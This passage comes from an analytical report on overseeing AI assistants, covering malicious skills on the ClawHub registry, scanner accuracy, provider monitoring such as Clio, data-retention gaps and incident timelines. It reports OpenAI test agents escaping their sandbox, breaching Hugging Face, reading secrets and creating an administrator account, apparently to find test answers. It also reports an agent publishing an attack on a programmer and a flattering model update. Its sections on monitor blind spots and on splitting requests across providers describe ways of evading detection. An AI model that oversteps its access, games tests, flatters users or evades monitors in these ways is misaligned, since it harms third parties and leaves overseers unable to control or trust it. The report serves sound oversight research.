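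If the base model's score predicted the configured assistant's score to within a point or two in nearly every case, laboratories could keep testing base models with little loss to users. Large gaps would be manageable if most of them came from a few popular skills or settings, which auditors could then test directly. Large gaps with no pattern would be the bad result, because auditing one assistant would not help predict how another behaves.

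With its customers' consent, a provider could run this study on its hosted assistants now, because it already has a list of them. For self-run assistants, OpenClaw's maintainers could have the installer invite a few randomly chosen new owners, then publish how many accepted. The owners who declined might well be those with the most to hide or the least time for security, so even a thousand clean results would put an upper bound on the failure rate only among owners who agree to be audited.

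## Whether registries can vet the add-ons users install

Auditors can't test every assistant, but a registry can check each skill before anyone installs it. ClawHub, the OpenClaw project's registry, is the obvious place to do this. Users can load skills from elsewhere, but most find theirs on ClawHub, according to *From Automation to Infection* (2026) by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs.

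A registry is a central point in an otherwise decentralised ecosystem. Nobody can repair every OpenClaw installation at once, but ClawHub's staff can stop all further downloads of a bad skill by removing it. They can do this without reading anybody's mail, so supporters of user control have less reason to object to this power than to most central powers. However, removing a skill doesn't delete copies already installed, and a shared catalogue also lets a single attacker reach many users.

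### The malware campaign of early 2026

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on the ClawHub registry, which had virtually no security review, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. A few more followed, and on 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386, including 354 from an account named hightower6eu.

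Most of these skills contained no malware themselves. Koi (2026), the security company that named the campaign ClawHavoc, describes professional-looking documentation that told users the skill needed a "prerequisite" to work. The prerequisite was a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Many of the fakes targeted cryptocurrency traders, but 17 claimed to connect an assistant to Gmail and Google's other office services. The owner of the mail assistant could have chosen one of them while looking for her Gmail skill.

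Outside researchers discovered the campaign. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and Koi announced on 1 February that 341 were malicious. Paul McCarty, who studies software vulnerabilities, published a similar finding the same day in OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). He found the first malicious skill within a few minutes, because many had the harmful command in plain text in the opening paragraph.

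On 2 February VirusTotal reported 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu alone. Antivirus engines had missed one of them, a fake Yahoo Finance skill, because the file contained almost no code. VirusTotal's language model detected the deception by analysing the skill's instructions.

McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team several times, and Steinberger told him he was too busy to address the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. Within days, however, the project had removed many of the skills by hand, and Steinberger had added a reporting feature that hides any skill reported by three different users. But on 5 February Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them. Some of those downloads probably came from researchers and automated programs,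 so the total is not a count of victims.

OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the announcement to 7 February. The registry automatically approves skills that VirusTotal's language model classifies as benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills daily in case a clean one becomes malicious. OpenClaw admitted that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can contain harmful instructions written in ordinary language that matches no known virus. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that some malicious skills still got past the scanners between February and May.

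### Why the counts differ

Koi counted 341 malicious skills listed at one moment. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages, which were all it could find in ClawHub's historical repository up to 5 February, including those already taken down. The 1,184 should therefore not be treated as a share of the 2,857 skills that Koi audited.

Nearly all the difference between Antiy's total and McCarty's 386 comes from three accounts. Antiy attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu, where McCarty had counted 354, and another 450 to two accounts not on his list. The hightower6eu account had published the same skills repeatedly under slightly different names, including 28 copies of one fake updater, so there are far more packages than different attacks.

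*ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. It judged skills against a standard list of security risks for language models, and it included a shopping skill that collected full credit card details, which Koi's list did not. Its definition was therefore broader than Koi's in at least one respect, so the lower total probably has more to do with timing. A sample taken before the mass upload, or after the removals, would have missed most of hightower6eu's copies.

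Later studies defined malicious skills differently. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills that researchers confirmed by hand, though they didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separates skills that hide an attack from openly offensive tools for security testing, and finds 82 of the hidden kind among 134,934 skills in three marketplaces. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the registry's own automated verdicts, which labelled 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious.

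| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub around 1 February | Malicious skills, each checked by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub's history up to 5 February | Malicious packages, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi | ClawHub up to 16 February, when it had over 10,700 skills | Running total of malicious skills | 824 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 ClawHub skills | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
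| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 ClawHub skills on 31 May | Automated verdict of malicious | 206 (0.3%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 skills in three marketplaces | Hidden malice only | 82 (0.06%) |

Scanning may well have helped reduce the share of skills found to be malicious from 11.9% in February to 0.3% in May, but the drop doesn't show how much it helped. The May figure leaves out malicious skills that the automated review missed, and the registry had grown more than twentyfold. Including suspicious skills would raise the May figure to 38%, though most suspicious skills are not attacks.

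### How much people look at skills

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined what the ClawHub registry had to govern after the boom in skills. Its listings grew from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June, a period of 91 days. Manual reviewers would have had to work almost twice as fast to check the same share of skills.

Users could make up for some of this by reading skills and commenting on them, but in June only 1.72% of listings had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a comment nor a star. Some people no doubt read a skill carefully without commenting, but that doesn't help the next person who considers installing it.

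Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for evidence of 12 kinds of privileged capability, such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords. They found at least one kind in 85.06% of the skills, and evidence of running commands in 58.08%. Their software matches patterns such as web addresses and blocks of commands, so it would flag almost any useful Gmail skill. A match doesn't show that a skill uses a capability, let alone abuses it. Skills with no stars or comments showed slightly fewer kinds of capability on average than skills with comments.

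Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven features, such as a skill's number of downloads, stars or versions, predicted which skills would still be listed in July. None did so consistently, and the relationship with downloads reversed between March and June. Staying listed isn't the same as being safe, but these results give registries little reason to base a trust score on popularity.

### How accurate the scanners are

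By June, ClawHub had results from VirusTotal, from a static analysis tool that searched files for risky patterns, and from a scanner that used a large language model (LLM). All three gave a usable result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446.

A flag in this study means a skill needs review, not that it is malicious. The LLM scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

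To find out how often the scanners' flags were right, Xiong and Zhang drew 180 skills from a pool of 276 and weighted them to represent that pool. Two people with software security experience labeled the skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills, each for a definite concern that a person should look into, such as a risk to privacy or money. A sensitive capability alone was not enough.

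| Scanner | Sensitivity: share of skills needing review that it flagged | Specificity: share of other skills that it left alone | Precision: share of its flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

All three scanners together would still miss a good deal. Of the skills in the pool that no scanner flagged, the reviewers thought 24.16% needed attention.

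Suppose a registry runs the LLM scanner on 1,000 new skills, of which 50 need review:

- The scanner flags 61.06% of the 50, or about 31, and misses the other 19.
- It leaves alone 81.28% of the remaining 950 and wrongly flags the rest, about 178.
- The registry's staff therefore receive about 209 flags, of which only 31, or roughly 15%, are correct.

Precision was much higher in the study because a far larger share of the pool (about 39%, judging by the published rates) needed review. Staff could handle 209 flags, but if they raised the threshold to save time, they would miss more than 19.

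These rates may not hold for the whole registry. To make sure reviewers and scanners had judged the same files, Xiong and Zhang used only skills whose current version exactly matched a public archive from 20 March. This excluded everything published or updated later and left 276 skills, less than half a percent of the 61,990. Even within the pool, the LLM scanner's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%. In practice, the scanner flagged over a third of ClawHub's skills, far more than the 21% in the example. Either many more than 5% of skills need review or the scanner raises more false alarms outside the pool.

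Scanners can disagree because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal with SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that checks a skill's instructions for excessive or poorly disclosed powers. Of the skills that ClawHub had judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of those ClawHub had judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. VirusTotal mostly recognises known malware in files, so it is poorly suited to catching a file that contains no malware but asks for too much access. For about a quarter of its malicious verdicts, ClawHub had no flag from any scanner and relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

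ClawHub's final verdicts come from a language model too, so they can't prove that either tool was right. They do show why blocking every suspicious skill would be a mistake. One suspicious skill was a remote control for Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it also accepted commands through channels that weren't clearly disclosed. A warning and a better description would probably be enough. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of scanners on two skill marketplaces, also suggests that the scanners wrongly classify many skills as malicious.

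### What openness contributed

The February campaign gives some support for trusting open systems. Koi and McCarty could examine the skills without OpenClaw's permission, and they published their findings within about a day of the mass upload. VirusTotal's analysis then showed why antivirus engines had missed some of the skills. OpenClaw did no scanning itself, so the attack would probably have lasted longer if outsiders had been unable to read the files.

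The same facts suggest that openness alone provides weak protection. The first malicious skills were available for several days, some with their harmful commands in plain sight, before anyone publicly reported them. The people who did were specialists, and Koi sells products that protect companies from bad add-ons. Specialists will keep looking for large campaigns, because these are worth finding and attract publicity. They have much less reason to read a little-used Gmail skill that forwards one message in a hundred to a stranger.

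Outsiders also depend on the registry to keep its data public. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public GitHub archive of skill files, which they had copied in March, became inaccessible, and ClawHub stopped publishing the text of user comments. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat all of the measurements from the live site. OpenClaw may have had a good reason to close the archive, because OpenSourceMalware had complained in February that most of the malicious skills were still available there.

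OpenClaw has since released another public dataset, from Koc and colleagues, which contains cleaned text from 67,453 skills and the results of three scanners. It includes some skills that people had confirmed as malicious, but the first version doesn't identify them. Researchers can use it to study why scanners disagree, but they would need to label the skills themselves to find out which scanner is right.

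### How closed stores compare

Company-run stores have dealt with malicious add-ons for much longer. Antiy CERT, whose company has helped Chinese phone makers design checks for their app stores, says stores such as Apple's and Google's developed their defences over years of fighting attackers. These defences now include review before listing, automated analysis, manual spot checks, and teams that respond to user reports. ClawHub has added automated analysis and a reporting feature, but it still approves a skill automatically if the scan finds nothing.

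Central control doesn't guarantee good vetting either. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which found weak checks and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Developers could also alter software on their own servers to change how a skill worked after Amazon had approved it. A ClawHub skill that fetches instructions from a website could change in the same way, and rescanning the skill file daily would not reveal it. Browser add-on stores also carry infringing extensions that resemble ones they have already vetted, and these stay available after researchers find them.

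Nobody appears to have run Xiong and Zhang's test on a closed store, so detection rates can't be compared. But ClawHub's mistakes are likely to do more damage. The security company Lakera points out that browser extensions and phone apps have to work within specific permissions, while a skill can run with all of its user's access to the computer. An OpenClaw owner can confine a skill to a sealed-off environment but has to set that up. ClawHub would therefore need better vetting than a phone store to give its users the same protection.

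Reviewing all 65,000 skills by hand is unrealistic, but a registry could start with the ones people use most. In Xiong and Zhang's data, the top 1% of skills, about 650, account for 21% of downloads. At 15 minutes each, one person could read them in about four weeks, though someone would also have to check every update. Attackers would also have a reason to fake their download figures. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this before the February campaign by artificially boosting a skill containing a backdoor, which many users downloaded.

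## Who can see what an assistant is doing

Suppose a malicious Gmail skill gets past a registry's scanners and forwards one in a hundred of the user's emails to a stranger. Someone could still catch it by monitoring the assistant while it runs. Whether a particular company could do so depends partly on how the skill works.

If the skill contains only written instructions, the model has to issue a command to forward each email, and the company that runs the model receives that command. If the skill includes a script, the model may issue only the command to run it. The script then forwards the emails from the owner's computer, and the company sees the command and any text the script prints when it finishes. An attacker can make both the command and the printed text look harmless.

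### What each party can see

A provider that hosts the whole assistant, whether basic or configurable, also runs the harness, so it can record what the script did. However, the maker of an add-on may run part of it on its own servers, and the provider then sees only what that part receives and returns.

Even a host doesn't always see the effects of how an assistant is used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts, translate messages and compile daily reports on their victims. Their inputs suggested they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

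When the operator runs the harness and pays for a provider's model, the provider still receives the context of each call, including letters and memories, but not anything the harness leaves out. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when Claude operates a customer's computer, the customer's own system captures and stores the screenshots and files. Employers can also see sessions through a compliance service that Anthropic offers organisations, which keeps transcripts of sessions run on employees' machines for six years by default.

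With open weights on her own machine, the owner alone has the session record, which includes the script's actions if her harness logs them.

Google can see that an authorised program sent each forwarded email and who received it, but not the instructions that led to it. Because people often forward emails, the forwarding alone may not look suspicious. The operator of a website that the assistant reads can log which pages it fetched, but may mistake it for a person unless the request carries an agent identifier. Researchers, regulators and the people whose emails went to the stranger can see almost nothing of what the assistant does.

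### How a provider monitors millions of conversations

A large provider handles far too many conversations for its staff to read, so it screens them with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of content. These check conversations as they happen and can block them or flag them for a person to review.

Classifiers look for harms that their developers have thought of. To find others, Anthropic built a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in five steps:

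1. A model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as its language and topic, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each description of a topic into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists, and groups the ones that are closest together.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
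4. The software arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by, for example, how often the classifiers flagged the conversations in each group.

For general research, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run of 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. A run of 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

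In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, and a system that does this very well can still miss a lot of harm.

Clio is most useful for finding patterns that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them. Clio also led them to people reselling access to Claude without permission. Anthropic's staff review the evidence in such cases, and the company does not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

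Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for gaps in the classifiers. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers were those in use in 2024, and Anthropic has since updated some of them.

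Clio can't detect what happens outside the conversation, and it may miss misuse spread across several companies' models. It is also poor at finding a single extreme case because it groups similar conversations.

### What monitoring has caught

Providers' own reports are strong evidence that monitoring catches serious criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned more accounts than this, but the analysis included only cases with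 enough detail for a thorough study.

A provider can sometimes see an attacker's work in great detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose planning and attacks covered more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had automated much of its work, and when security software detected one of its programs, AI agents rewrote the program until nothing detected it. Anthropic could describe the group's tools, its targets and how it stole data.

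The same report describes a less reassuring case. Criminals stole a company's key for paid access to an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key makes an attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

We can't work out from these reports what share of misuse providers catch, because nobody knows how much they miss. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and some of their leads come from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among its sources. The people in these reports also set out to do harm. A well-meaning owner whose assistant forwards her letters to a stranger looks quite different from a ransomware gang, so the published cases give little idea of whether a provider would notice her problem.

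Catching someone also doesn't always stop him. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. His other inputs showed that the wider effort used locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models. OpenAI learned this because he returned to ChatGPT for help with his reports. If he had used a local model for those too, OpenAI would have known about the plan but not that anyone had carried it out.

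### Zero-retention contracts and cloud resellers

To find a pattern across conversations, a provider normally has to keep them long enough to compare them. Many organisations don't want their conversations kept. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's replies once the model has answered. Only approved organisations can get these agreements, so the owner of the mail assistant probably wouldn't have one, but her bank or lawyer might.

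When a customer has a zero data retention agreement, the provider can still check each request as it arrives. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic also keeps its classifiers' results for these customers, and OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio, even when using it to investigate abuse.

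Some attacks are hard to recognise from one request. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason the company keeps prompts and replies for 30 days when customers use its strongest models, a rule that took effect in June 2026. By default, no Anthropic staff can read these messages. A small group of reviewers can read them in some cases, for example when automated systems flag something, and the reviewers can't alter the record of what they opened.

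Cloud resellers complicate this further. Amazon Bedrock, for example, lets companies use models from Anthropic and other developers on Amazon's cloud. *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a setting under which Amazon stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's developer. So if a customer chooses this setting for an older Claude model, neither Amazon nor Anthropic has a transcript. According to InfoQ (2026), administrators can impose the setting on all of a company's accounts.

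Anthropic applies the 30-day rule to its strongest models on every platform, so customers can't avoid it by going through Amazon. It is less clear who has the data. AWS describes the setting that certain models require as an instruction to retain data and share it with the models' developers, but Anthropic says the data Bedrock retains stays in AWS's environment. If so, an attacker who uses one account at Amazon and another at Anthropic leaves part of the evidence with each company.

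Both big laboratories have announced ways to look for patterns without holding the data. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI had published no technical details when it previewed the system in August, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

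Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a different design, in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, and any flags go to the customer's staff.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and replies are afterwards | Can software compare them over time? | Who reviews a flag |
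|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Nowhere | No, except through saved classifier results | Provider, without the conversation |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes | A small group at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's storage | Yes | Customer |
| Private Safety Processing | Nowhere, according to OpenAI | Yes, according to OpenAI | Not public at the preview |

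Anthropic's design should work well when someone steals a bank's key, because the bank wants to know. It offers much less protection when the customer is responsible for the misuse, since the warning goes to that customer. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers and now offers it to eligible organisations, but its announcement included no figures on how much misuse the software detects.

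### Exposed servers

Zero-retention contracts limit what a provider keeps, but a person who runs open weights at home has no provider. The best-known attempt to look at such systems from outside is *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by the security research group SentinelLABS. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to look for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

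The scan found 175,108 of these exposed servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were online only briefly, and the researchers saw 36% of them just once. About 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the activity they observed. More than 48% of all the servers advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions such as running a command.

The scan counted only servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It missed owners who kept the default setting, so it doesn't measure how many people run their own models. It doesn't measure misuse either. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about one in 870, with standard prompts that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The real number may be higher because the scan could read only the prompts that servers disclosed, but such a prompt doesn't show that anyone used it to do harm.

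SentinelLABS describes the persistent servers as "configured for action", which may overstate the evidence on tools. A server can advertise tool calling even if its model isn't connected to a harness, let alone to anyone's email.

The scan is better evidence about visibility, because the researchers could list a server's models and advertised features but not see what people were using them for. They also couldn't classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method. Many of these servers require no password, so a spammer could run work on one while the owner pays for the electricity, and the model's developer would never know. A cloud provider could shut down a server it hosts, but often nobody has that power over a computer in someone's house. The servers also mostly run the same few families of models, so a single flaw could affect many of them.

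### Seeing more or recognising more

Seeing an incident and recognising it are different things, and a monitor has to do both. If incidents are equally common in the activity it sees and the activity it doesn't, the chance of noticing one is:

chance of noticing = share of activity seen × chance of recognising an incident when seen

Losing sight of half the incidents doesn't have to make oversight worse, if whoever sees the other half is twice as good at recognising them. A provider that sees every incident and recognises 30% of them notices as many as a monitor that sees half and recognises 60% of those. Anthropic's classifiers showed a difference about that large, flagging 31% of conversations in one worrying group and 60% in another.

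The formula overestimates how many incidents are noticed if people who mean harm choose activity that nobody monitors. Suppose the second monitor still sees half of all activity, but only a tenth of incidents occur in that half. It then notices 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, of incidents. The formula still works for accidents, because the assistants' owners aren't trying to hide.

Recognition also improves when a monitor can connect several conversations with one account. If a classifier has an independent 31% chance of flagging each harmful conversation, it will flag at least one of five with probability 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. But the chances often aren't independent. Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and someone who asked for five translations might get all five past them for the same reason.

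### When the work is split between providers

A harness can send each request to a different model, so a pattern that would be obvious from all the requests together may not be visible to any one company. For example, a fraudster might ask for a list of local businesses, a realistic invoice, a program that sends emails and a translation of the replies. Each request looks innocent, and the fraud is apparent only to someone who can see all four.

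If each of four requests goes at random to one of two providers, the chance that a single provider gets all four, and so sees the whole pattern, is 2 × (1/2)^4, or 1/8. With three providers it falls to 3 × (1/3)^4, or 1/27.

If each provider can recognise the fraud from any three of the four requests, the chance of detection rises from 1/8 to 5/8, because ten of the 16 ways to divide the requests between two providers give one of them at least three. Better detection can therefore offset some of the effect of splitting the requests, though a fraudster who knows this can avoid detection by sending two to each provider.

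Some people split their work between different companies' models. By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding that the groups it disrupted appeared to do this. The agent that caused trouble for the maintainers of matplotlib, a charting library, also used several providers. Neither example shows how often people do this to avoid detection, because they may also choose models for their strengths or prices.

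### What the owner knows

The operator's harness has all four requests, wherever it sent them. Its log can also include things no provider receives, such as the files a script opened or the changes it made to memory.

The owner also knows things that aren't in any log. If the Gmail skill forwards a letter to an address that looks like an accountant's, the provider sees an ordinary email, but the owner knows she doesn't have an accountant. Anthropic's false alarms about job applications happened because a monitor evaluated text without information about the people involved.

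Large companies make a similar argument. When Anthropic asked its business customers who should review flags, many wanted their own staff to do it, partly because the law restricts who may read certain documents and their teams are already trained and cleared. But unlike these companies, the owner of a mail assistant has no security department and may never open the assistant's log.

She also can't see anyone else's log. If 5,000 people have installed the skill, each might notice at most one odd email, without any sign that the others had one too.

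### Pooling evidence without pooling mail

Providers already share some of what they find. Anthropic, for example, passes intelligence about operations it disrupts to authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate. This works for a spy ring that a team of investigators has studied, but it doesn't help with thousands of minor oddities on people's own computers.

Clio suggests how owners might pool reports of unusual behaviour. Each harness would write a short description of anything unusual on the owner's machine, such as "this skill forwarded an email to an address not in the contacts", and leave out names and contents. A shared service would group similar descriptions and publish only those that came from enough installations. The registry could then examine the skill and remove it. Anthropic has shown that it can summarise and group its own traffic this way, but nobody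 appears to have shown that the method works across assistants that people run themselves.

Privacy would be a serious problem even without the emails. Tamkin and colleagues concede that they can't formally guarantee that Clio protects privacy, and they rely on tests instead. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

As with agent identifiers, protecting privacy makes offenders harder to find. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the check for private information, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A pool that kept those protections would miss anything that happened to only a few of its members. Even without them, it would catch few fraudsters, since a fraudster can decline to take part or send false reports.

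Such a pool is much better suited to reporting malicious skills, because owners whose assistants have been tricked have good reason to report honestly. If one in twenty of the Gmail skill's 5,000 users took part, up to 250 installations could report it, well above a minimum of, say, 50. At the same rate, a skill with 200 users would produce at most ten reports and stay hidden.

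## How quickly incidents are traced, stopped, repaired and reported

A provider should be able to respond to incidents faster than scattered owners can, because it keeps the records and can change every copy of a hosted model at once. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI withdrew a faulty model quickly, but it took much longer to notice what its own agents were doing and longer still to tell one of the victims.

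### Four dated incidents

Three of the four incidents below involve OpenAI. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. In June 2026 one of its agents got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and in July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was training or testing these agents, so the two cases provide evidence about how well a developer monitors its own systems but little evidence about assistants the public uses. The fourth incident involves a user-run OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a volunteer programmer.

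| Stage | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 | MJ Rathbun, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 24 April | 11 July | 18 June | About 11 February |
| Someone noticed | By 27 April | Hugging Face, during the attack; OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | The victim, the same day |
| Traced | Provisional explanation on 2 May | 20 July | By 12 August | Operator came forward after 6 days, without a name |
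| Stopped | Eased on 27 April, withdrawn on 28 and 29 April | Hugging Face ended the attack by 13 July; OpenAI began stopping its agents on 19 July | No sign of continuing access | Account inactive about a week later |
| Repaired | 29 April, with the old version back | Rebuilding began around 20 July | Work under way by 14 September | Agent apologised, but its attack stayed online |
| Victims told | Public statement within days | 20 July | 10 September | Nobody had to tell him |

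Four cases are too few to show how quickly incidents are usually handled under each arrangement. All four also became public, but when a self-run assistant deletes its owner's files, usually no one writes a timeline of what happened.

### How OpenAI withdrew a bad update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account of the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI released the update over a Thursday and Friday. Staff monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after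 complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old model back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to install anything or know about the problem to get the fix.

OpenAI was also able to repair the model before it understood the fault, because it could return to a version that worked without knowing the cause. On 2 May it still had only an "early assessment" that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. One of these changes was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

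Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

Flattery is also one of the easier faults to notice, since anyone who talks to the model can see it. A fault that appeared in one conversation in 10,000 could have lasted much longer. Restoring the old model couldn't undo any decisions people had already made on the flattering model's advice.

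### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models weren't supposed to have internet access, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they got it through Artifactory, a program OpenAI had provided to supply them with software packages. They then found login details exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to their test tasks. By 13 July they had copied four private code repositories.

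OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent with internet access it shouldn't have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the right evaluation and found that agents were passing messages through Artifactory. The on-call staff still decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision when the technical report appeared.

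On 5 July, after the agents overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable, responders found that something had taken administrator control of it. They took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it, then restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Central monitoring had raised alarms, but according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detection and response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

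Hugging Face itself discovered the break-in and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, ended it two days later. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Another alert reached OpenAI on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI store, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They also took control of the machine they were running on and created a new administrator account. The agents worked fast enough to do all this within a response time that would be respectable for most security alerts.

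Tracing the Hugging Face attack took until the next day. OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange. Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified the culprit once they compared it.

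Even a company that runs every copy of a model can lose track of some. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they had to shut down another version they had missed.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company had suitable monitoring but wasn't using it on its most dangerous tests. That would make the incident weaker evidence against hosted assistants than it first appears, though it would still be evidence about how reliably a provider uses its powers.

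### Eighty-four days to a warning

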